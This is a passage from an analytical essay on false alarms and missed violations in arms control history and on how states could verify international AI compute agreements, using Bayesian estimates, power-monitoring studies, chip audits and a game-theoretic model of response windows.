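A site visit settled the next case. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had found a huge underground construction site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. Analysts feared that it would house a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Either would have violated a 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium programme. North Korea demanded $300 million for access. After months of talks it agreed to a visit, and the United States promised food aid while denying that this was payment. In May 1999 an American team found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex that was poorly suited to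 either purpose. A second visit a year later found no significant change.

The inspectors learned what was in the tunnels, but not whether North Korea was complying elsewhere. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of working secretly on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the 1994 agreement collapsed. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at a different site. When an alarm proves false, a government should consider cheating less likely at the site it inspected, but it has learned much less about other sites.

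Some suspicions were resolved without an inspection. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could discuss compliance in private. In 1973 the Americans asked about new Soviet silos that might hold banned missiles. The Soviets replied that the silos were launch control centres. After further talks and more satellite observation, the United States accepted this explanation and closed the matter in 1977. The Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos were blocking their satellites' view, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

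### Yellow rain and Iraq

In September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found the toxins in samples from the region. Such use would have seriously violated the Biological Weapons Convention. UN investigators interviewed refugees but could not enter Laos or Cambodia, and their findings were inconclusive.

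Other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins but did find pollen in the yellow spots. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate together in flight. Meselson's team was caught in such a shower in Thailand in 1984. Some US officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to the weapon, but the grains had lost their protein, as they do when bees digest them. The US government never formally withdrew its accusation, and a few analysts still defend it. Bee droppings explain the spots but not everything the refugees reported, and investigators never examined the sites of the alleged attacks soon enough to find out more.

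The alarm about Iraq had far worse consequences. By 2002 the American and British governments believed that Iraq was rebuilding the weapons programmes it had promised to give up after the 1991 Gulf War. They pointed to aluminium tubes that might be parts for uranium centrifuges, documents about buying uranium from Niger, and an informant's description of mobile biological laboratories. There was also a precedent for their suspicion, since Iraq had earlier come close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

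UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By early March, nuclear inspectors had established that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries, and had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Inspectors also found one real breach, a missile that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying its stock. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, said the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March 2003. Eighteen months later, an American-led survey team concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

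Much of the biological evidence had come from a single informant, codenamed Curveball, whose claims had filled almost a hundred intelligence reports, so those reports could not confirm one another. Leaders who already believed that Iraq was good at hiding weapons could also dismiss inspections that found nothing. For example, if a government is 90% sure that a rival has banned weapons and thinks inspectors would find them 80% of the time, a clean inspection should lower its estimate to 64%. If it thinks inspectors would find them only 20% of the time, its estimate should fall only to 88%.

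### Violations that went unanswered

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 while secretly expanding the programme it banned. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year. Moscow said people had eaten contaminated meat, and for years some Western scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible. A senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 described the wider programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. In 1994 Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

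The alarm was correct, but the treaty gave other states few ways to pursue it. It had no inspectors, and although a state could complain to the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union had a veto there. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, rate the verification provisions of arms control treaties from 0 to 100 and give this convention about 19. The researchers chose the weights themselves, but few weightings would make the convention look strict. The United States was also making its yellow rain accusation at the time, so other governments had to assess a real violation and a probable false alarm together, with no good way to check either.

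Strong provisions do not guarantee a quick response. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Wan and colleagues give it about 54, one of their highest scores. But its inspections ended in 2001, and several years later Russia began testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range of more than 500 kilometres. According to US intelligence, Russia hid this by testing the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed in some circumstances, and at shorter range from a mobile one.

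The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and announced the violation in 2014, but gave few details in public. Russia denied it. The treaty's consultative commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute, and by early 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. By then Russia had finished testing the missile and put it into service. Because the decisive evidence was secret, allies and the public had to take much of the American case on trust.

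### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

A similar dispute is still open. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US arms control official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

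*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a very small event, of magnitude 2.75. US officials said it came from China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. DiNanno said that China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities, a method called decoupling.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide monitoring network, neither confirmed nor rejected the charge. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected two very small events, twelve seconds apart, at the time in question. The network can identify nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so the data could not show what had caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal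 that could have come from an explosion but warned that earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when only one good station records them.

A nuclear test can be muffled by setting it off in an underground cavity, which is called decoupling, so a monitoring network's failure to confirm a test is little evidence that none took place. Liang cites a US National Academies estimate that a cavity in hard rock reduces a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne test would then look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes, which the network would probably fail to identify.

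CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found nothing conclusive for or against the charge. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of records from the wider region with a more sensitive method and found 30 small events. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining and other industry. Small seismic events are therefore common in the region, but this does not explain the signal the Americans cite.

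Washington made its accusation more than five years after the event. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, says that the delay and the lack of on-site inspections make the dispute hard to resolve. The test ban treaty allows inspections only once it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. As with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the states cannot use the best way to settle the dispute until they ratify.

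The two governments have at least kept talking. In September Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of confidential talks about China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. At the end of that month, the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). In October CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that China had first raised the idea of such visits and that the two sides had discussed opening nuclear laboratories to each other. Laboratory visits could make future alarms easier to resolve, but they are unlikely to reveal what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

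### Why some alarms ended and others grew

| Alarm | What investigators could examine | Time to a firm answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kara Sea, 1997 | Seismic records from several countries | Under three months | US dropped the suspicion |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998 | The site itself, after negotiation | Nine months | Agreement survived until 2002 |
| Soviet silos, 1973 | Satellite images and Soviet explanations | About four years | US closed the matter |
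| Soviet test yields, 1976 | Distant seismic readings; Soviet test data only from 1988 | At least twelve years | Both kept to the limit, but ratification stalled |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Refugee reports and samples, but not the sites | About three years for the spots | US never withdrew the charge |
| Iraq, 2002 | Sites in Iraq, for under four months | About two years | War |
| Lop Nur, 2026 | Distant seismic records and satellite images | Still open | Talks continue |

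The relevant evidence was accessible in the first two cases, unlike in most of the others. Access to territory was not always necessary, since shared seismic records were enough in the Kara Sea case. But access to evidence alone did not prevent war in Iraq, where inspectors were correcting the main errors when the invasion began.

A consultative body helped when both sides wanted an answer. The silo dispute lasted four years without becoming a public crisis, partly because officials could ask questions in private and wait for more evidence. The INF commission could not help in this way when one state had decided to break the treaty and deny it.

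These cases cannot show how much each factor mattered, because there are few of them and access, patience and good relations often occurred together. They are also a biased sample, since private settlements rarely attract attention and undiscovered violations do not appear at all. Baker found no known major failure among the strongest verification systems, but that record also omits undiscovered violations. Most of the accusations here are American, and the United States publishes more about its suspicions than most governments do. The cases cannot be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, because nobody has counted the signals that analysts examined and dismissed.

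Governments' existing preferences also influenced how they treated the evidence. The Clinton administration wanted the test ban and had reason to welcome the finding that the Kara Sea event was an earthquake. The Reagan administration opposed further limits on testing and kept repeating a charge that its critics had largely explained. In 2026 Washington accused China a few months after President Trump had said the United States would resume testing. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reported that an official who repeated the accusation also said the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests. That timing gives China grounds for suspicion, but it does not make the accusation false. A government that values an agreement may also be slow to act on a real violation, as the United States was with the Russian missile.

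## Ambiguous signs of AI activity

Companies train and run AI models every day, and a forbidden training run needs the same chips, buildings, electricity and staff as permitted work. Most outward signs of a violation are therefore also signs of a growing industry. Nuclear testing is different because, although an earthquake can look like a test, nuclear explosions are not a routine part of business. Monitors inside a data centre can observe AI computation more directly, but they are subject to innocent errors of their own.

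### A large order of chips

Suppose a cloud company in State B orders 50,000 advanced chips. State A fears that B's government will take some of them for a secret training project. But the company may be expanding, replacing old chips or stocking up before new export controls take effect.

Bayes' rule shows how little the order reveals. Say A's analysts start with a 5% chance that B has a secret project, which is odds of 1 to 19. A government with such a project needs chips, so they put the chance of an order like this within a year at 60%. Without a project they put it at 50%, because the cloud market is growing anyway. The odds after the order are

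1 × 0.6 to 19 × 0.5, or 0.6 to 9.5,

a probability of 5.9%. The order fits the theory of a secret project very well, but it fits the innocent theory almost as well, so the estimate rises by less than one percentage point.

The location of the chips is much better evidence. Suppose inspectors visit the company and cannot find 10,000 of them. If that would happen 40% of the time with a secret project and 4% of the time without one (because of late deliveries, resale or bad records), the probability of a secret project rises to 39%. If they find every chip installed and serving customers, which would happen 30% of the time with a project and 90% of the time without one, the probability falls to 2%.

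*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting this kind of evidence routinely by checking where randomly chosen chips are and who owns them, from manufacture until destruction. Chips sold before an agreement began would be harder to trace.

### Buildings, electricity and unexplained chip time

A new data centre could house a hidden cluster or an ordinary cloud service. Once A knows about the order for 50,000 chips, a new building and a request for grid power add almost no evidence of a hidden cluster, because the chips would need space and electricity whatever their purpose. Treating the order, the building and the power request as three separate warnings would therefore count the same expansion three times.

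Electricity use is also a less specific sign of AI activity than chips. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has many other uses, although AI data centres draw unusually large amounts in a small space and often have their own substations. Water use is even less helpful, because some data centres use a lot of water for cooling and others use very little.

How useful power consumption is as a sign of a violation depends on the compute limit. A run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would occupy about 320 Nvidia H100 chips for three months at 40% of their top speed. The chips would draw about half a megawatt, roughly as much as a large office building. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would draw around 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Satellite images and grid records can therefore help find very large clusters but are nearly useless for enforcing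 that ceiling. To learn what a suspicious building is for, a state would need suppliers' records or a visit, preferably during construction, when inspectors can check that the plans show every room.

In a declared data centre, the warning sign may be chip time that the operator's declarations do not account for. Hidden training would produce such a gap, but so would failed jobs that engineers had to restart, unlogged hardware tests, or permitted software that ran less efficiently than the inspectors had calculated.

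Even a small amount of unexplained computing can matter. If 5% of the work of 100,000 chips is unexplained over a quarter, the missing chip time is enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or sixteen runs at the draft's ceiling. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors leave a margin of error, and consider them best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. Job logs and customers' bills could explain some of the missing time, and inspectors could re-run some of the declared jobs to see how much chip time they need. Checking whether a declared use makes sense also helps. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

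### Surprising models and missing papers

A sudden gain in capability may mean that a developer has secretly exceeded a limit on computing. It may also mean that the developer found a better algorithm, collected better data, let the model work longer on each question or held back a finished model for several months. The developer may also have copied a rival's outputs, which an agreement might or might not forbid. If the developer publishes the model's weights and training method, outsiders can estimate how much computing it needed and try to reproduce the gain. They can learn far less about a model available only through a website.

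Silence can be informative too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb, which it was. Physicists had published freely on fission until then, so their silence needed a special explanation. AI companies, however, already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI, for example, withheld the size and training details of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition as well as safety. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret state project, but is much more likely to have taken a job at such a company.

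A group of specialists who all stop attending conferences and leave no trace of a new employer would raise more suspicion. Interviews and whistleblowers could then provide better evidence, because large projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but warn that automated research could leave fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

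### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. A month earlier DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and about $5.6 million of chip time, not counting earlier research and experiments. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia had altered to comply with US export rules. Investors concluded that advanced AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

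Observers offered three explanations:

- Hidden chips. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but its figure included types that Nvidia had sold legally in China.
- Copying. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.
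- Better algorithms. DeepSeek had published its methods. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3's cost was roughly what the existing trend in efficiency predicted.

Anyone could check whether the declared chips were enough for the declared run. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, or piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours, and H800s running at full speed could perform about 10^25 operations in that time. The run needed about a third of the chips' top speed, which is ordinary. The claim was plausible without hidden chips, though no one could tell from this calculation whether DeepSeek owned others.

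Later evidence favoured the explanation that DeepSeek had better algorithms, but did not rule out the other two. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. They reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 H800 chips. They also disclosed that the company owned A100s, an older type of chip, and had used them in preparatory work. They said they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in V3's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Other groups meanwhile achieved large gains in reasoning with similar methods.

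The dispute over chips continued in June 2025, when a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The copying charge returned in September 2026, in the American accusation against six Chinese firms.

The explanations could all have been true, since a company can have good algorithms, undeclared chips and a rival's outputs at once. The training run that DeepSeek openly described was more than three times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so it would have broken a cap like that one whether or not the company had hidden chips.

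### Telling training from other work

Training repeatedly runs batches of data through a model, calculates how to reduce the model's errors and updates its weights. Inference, the everyday use of a finished model, does not update the weights. The difference shows up in a chip's electricity use.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software correctly sorted 97% of the recordings into training, inference and other work, even for models it had not seen before. That figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed violations, so a state could not use it directly in Bayes' rule.

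The result may not carry over to other settings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One classified every recording of prompt processing, a normal part of serving customers, as training. The other made this mistake on only 2.4% of those recordings but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

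*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggested another method, which Kimpson tested. Inspectors record a chip's power use while it does approved work, and later flag any power use that looks different. With a complete set of recordings, the method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in a day of inference, usually within three seconds.

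Kimpson's test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 2.5 million false alarms a quarter. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips departed from their declared work at once, but Kimpson did not test how often that would happen during permitted work. The rate is also uncertain because the chip was idle for most of those hours. It answered requests for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out several false alarms an hour during normal service.

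Honest gaps in the recordings cause many more false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. In a smaller check, a monitor given recordings from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An alarm means only that a chip is doing something undeclared, which could be a weather simulation. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove compliance either, because some faults in the recordings stop the monitor from raising one. Kimpson therefore recommends running known training jobs from time to time to see whether the monitor reacts.

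It is harder to tell what a whole data centre is doing than what one chip is doing. Large training runs make a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm as it drifts, tested only in simulation. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, the software detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators were not trying to hide them.

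There are 288 such windows in a day, so a compliant data centre would produce about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into a running test with a target false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. If inspectors at twenty data centres restarted the test every morning, that target rate would still give them an 84% chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter. Running the test continuously would keep the total risk at each data centre below 0.1%, provided that errors in different windows were independent. The researchers warn that errors might not be independent in a real data centre, where the same background work can continue for weeks.

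Innocent sources, such as large batches of inference and the circuits that regulate a chip's power, can produce a similar rhythm. Operators can also disguise training. The most effective disguise in the simulations escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but in a small-scale experiment it required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

| What researchers tested | Detection | False alarms |
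|---|---|---|
| One chip, software trained on examples of training and inference | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | Included in the 97%; 2.4% or 100% of prompt processing in a later test |
| One chip, comparison with recordings of approved work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | One in 8.8 hours, mostly idle |
| Simulated data centre, five minutes | At least 96% without disguise | 1%, set in advance |
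| Simulated data centre, one day | 87% with the best disguise | 3 in 2,000 days |

Nothing comparable exists for network traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips so that no group can take part in a large training run, which would prevent a violation instead of detecting one. Baker and colleagues also propose recording the data passing between chips and comparing it with the declared work, but they list both the recording devices and the analysis as unsolved research problems.

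### Running a computation again

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, points out that a power meter cannot confirm that a declared computation took place. Inspectors can check by rerunning a few randomly chosen jobs and comparing the results. But even an honestly declared job often gives a slightly different result when rerun. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a language model may then output a different word.

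*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this ambiguity by measuring how far an output departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. Both sides use the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, and more than 98% of tokens (words or parts of words) then match exactly. Given 300 tokens from a model and 300 from a version compressed to four bits per number, the method would rate the compressed version's text as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time.

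Smaller changes are harder to detect when honest operators use different chips. For one model, ordinary differences between two types of Nvidia chip partly hid a slight increase in the randomness of the output. Faults also occur without intent to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went unnoticed for weeks.

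In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that inspectors may not need to tolerate any difference between repeated runs. Runs matched to the last bit when they used the same chip type, software, number format and number of requests processed together, except in a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Operators would have to log one extra number for each step, the count of requests processed together.

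An exact test also depends on accurate records. Cankaya found that major updates to the underlying software changed a model's internal results by 1–5%. If an engineer installed such an update and forgot to log it, every later job could fail the check. The experiments do not show how often that would happen, because a researcher who controls every setting makes fewer mistakes than the staff of a busy data centre.

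### Counting chips

Chip counts have no measured error rate, and a hypothetical example shows why inspectors would need one. Suppose a state has a million registered chips and has diverted 1% of them to a secret site. Another 0.5% are missing from their recorded locations for innocent reasons, such as breakdowns and clerical errors. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be missing. In a compliant state with the same rate of innocent losses, the chance is still 78%, so a single missing chip is very weak evidence of diversion.

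The number of missing chips is more informative. Among 3,000 chips, inspectors should expect about 15 to be missing in the compliant state and 45 in the cheating one. If they raise an alarm when 30 or more are missing, they will detect the diversion about 99% of the time and accuse a compliant state less than once in 1,000 inspections. This works only if they know the ordinary rate of loss. If that rate is really 1.5%, the compliant state will also be missing about 45 chips, and a larger sample will not help inspectors tell the two states apart, as with the Soviet test yields.

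When Baker and colleagues assessed each verification method, they considered how often it would raise false alarms. But in 2025 many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested against determined opponents, so they had to rely largely on judgement.

| Method | Innocent causes of an alarm | Evidence on error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | Unrecorded types of work, inefficient software | Single chips and simulations |
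| Re-running jobs | Hardware faults, different chips, unlogged updates | Laboratory tests |
| Network monitoring | Traffic from unlogged or restarted jobs | None |
| Chip counts | Broken, resold or misfiled chips | None |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Misunderstandings, grudges | None for AI agreements |
| Satellite images | Other industrial buildings | None for AI agreements |

### What caused the mismatch?

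*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a paper by Cankaya, proposes a way for rival states to check each other's AI computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, hosts the paper. Under the proposal, devices would record the data entering and leaving AI servers. The operator would keep the records, and inspectors would receive only short codes calculated from them, which would no longer match if anyone altered the records. Inspectors would later pick records at random, and a secure computer would re-run the jobs and report whether they comply.

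Inspectors cannot tell why a check failed from the failure alone. The operator may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but a cheater can claim a malfunction too if inspectors always accept that excuse.

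Re-running the job exactly can narrow down the cause, because the pattern of rounding errors depends on the hardware and software used. Inspectors can repeat the check, then try the job with other permitted settings, such as last month's software.

| Cause | When inspectors repeat the check | When they try other permitted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Passing fault in the inspectors' computer | The mismatch disappears | No need |
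| Unlogged update or wrong number of requests | The mismatch remains | One setting reproduces the original result |
| Passing fault in the operator's chip | The mismatch remains | No setting reproduces it |
| Undeclared model or altered result | The mismatch remains | No setting reproduces it |

Inspectors cannot tell the last two causes apart from a single job, so they have to consider how often mismatches occur. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 1 and at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At the higher rate, 100,000 chips would have between six and seven errors in a quarter. If inspectors re-ran 1% of the work, they would have about a 6% chance of finding an error. Three unexplained mismatches would occur by chance in about one quarter out of 20,000.

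That would rule out scattered memory errors, but not every innocent cause. One defective chip can spoil hundreds of jobs, and a bug can spoil all of them. Inspectors would need to know whether the failures came from the same machine, whether they began on the day of a repair or an update, and whether they stopped when engineers replaced the part. Even if inspectors proved a violation, they might not know whether the data centre's owner or one of its customers was responsible.

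Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before relying on it, to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. They would also agree in advance on an investigation procedure that always ends by attributing a mismatch to error or malice. The design does not yet include such a procedure, and Cankaya asks readers how to create one that both sides would accept.

Any such investigation depends on the operator still having the records. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might store customers' data for only a few days to protect it, especially when inspectors have found no discrepancies. A pattern of failures may take a quarter to emerge, and by then the operator might have deleted the records of earlier jobs that could have exposed a faulty chip or a hidden model.

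## When a missed violation could not be undone

Forgiving a violation is safe only if a state can still respond to the next one. If a secret AI project gave one state a lasting lead, its rival might have no later chance to retaliate.

With the payoffs used so far, suppose a successful breakout gives the cheater 5 in every later quarter and its rival 0. If the rival catches the cheater in time, both return to the race and get 1 a quarter. Let D be the probability of catching it in time. Cheating is then worth D + 5(1 − D) per quarter and complying is worth 3, so the threat of returning to the race deters cheating only if D is at least 1/2. This threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor, because a more patient government cares more about both losing future cooperation and gaining future dominance.

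The victim also has much more to lose. It loses 3 for one quarter when an ordinary breach is missed, but a decisive one makes it lose 3 in every quarter from then on, a loss with a present value of 30 at δ = 0.9 and 60 at δ = 0.95.

### How much suspicion is enough

A state that suspects a breakout can make two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is cheating. If the state acts, it expects to lose (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. If it waits, it expects to lose *p* times the cost of a miss. Acting is better when

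*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

This rule gives the 25% threshold in the earlier example, where a miss was three times as harmful as a false accusation. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold drops to 1%. Of every 100 rivals a state acted against at that level of suspicion, 99 would be innocent.

A poor monitor may not reduce suspicion below such a low threshold. Suppose a government starts each quarter with a suspicion of 2%. If the precise monitor (80% detection, 5% false alarms) raises no alarm, suspicion falls to 0.4%, and the government can wait. If the poor monitor (50% detection, 20% false alarms) raises no alarm, suspicion falls only to 1.3%, which is still above the threshold. The government would then act every quarter, whether or not there was an alarm.

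The rule does not justify bombing a data centre on a 1% suspicion. It holds only if acting always stops the breakout, and the factor of 99 is right only if a false alarm does little harm. If an attack on an innocent nuclear-armed rival has a one-in-ten chance of starting a war as bad as losing the race, a false alarm is at least a tenth as bad as a miss, and the threshold rises to at least 9%. It rises further because a guilty rival might also go to war.

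Reversible responses shift the calculation the other way, because they do much less harm when the rival is innocent. In the next table, which uses illustrative numbers, a missed breakout does 100 units of harm. A strike prevents nine breakouts in ten but does 25 units of harm if the rival is innocent. A reversible step, such as suspending chip shipments until inspectors have visited, prevents six in ten and does 1 unit of harm. Each entry is the expected benefit compared with doing nothing.

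| Probability of cheating | Strike | Reversible step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −24 | −0.4 |
| 5% | −19 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | 14 |
| 60% | 44 | 36 |

If a strike is the only option, the state should strike when suspicion exceeds 22%. If it can also take the milder, reversible step, it should do so from about 1.6% and strike only above 44%. One alarm from the precise monitor raises a 2% suspicion to about 25%, which would justify a strike only if the reversible step were unavailable. That step also gives the state time to learn more, as long as the breakout isn't about to succeed.

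### A 32% chance of detection

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much time a state has to respond to cheating. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to pause AI capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research, but either can secretly resume. The response window is the time between the start of secret cheating and when answering it no longer helps. If the follower cheats, Gan sets the window at the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen position, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. If the leader cheats, Gan simply assumes a window of 12 months.

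Surviving adds 1 to each country's payoff, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and gets no answer in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
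| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, but the countries play only once. If monitors report the breakout within the window, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Restarting is in that country's own interest, since waiting would give it 0.6. If no report arrives in time, the cheater keeps 3.2.

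A would-be cheater gains 0.7 by succeeding and loses 1.5 by failing. With a 32% chance of detection, the expected gain (0.68 × 0.7) and the expected loss (0.32 × 1.5) are both about 0.48, so cheating no longer has a net benefit. The threat works even though a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, because the loss from failing is about twice the gain from succeeding.

That is enough to deter a government that has these payoffs and calculates correctly. A leader who wanted control more than Gan assumes, or who misjudged the odds, might try anyway and would probably succeed.

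Gan assumes that findings against a cheater arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 3.2% a month. Each country loses 27*m* to monitoring and gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 5.6%. Even at that limit, a breakout in the first months would succeed 51% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would require an *m* of 19% a month, more than three times the most either country would accept.

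### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's scenario, each country's computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. The follower stays the same distance behind the frozen frontier, but a secret project that starts later has more chips to cover that distance.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 1.64 |
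| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | 0.70 |

The value of cooperation falls to 1.0, the same as racing, when the window reaches 6.9 months in month 18.9. Monitors could still deter cheating after that, but they would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

The date depends heavily on the numbers Gan chose. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, the date falls to month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, the pause becomes safer and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement could begin at the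 baseline cost.

Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it follows from growing compute and appears in every variation that starts with a window. An agreement that also capped the number of chips would slow the shrinking.

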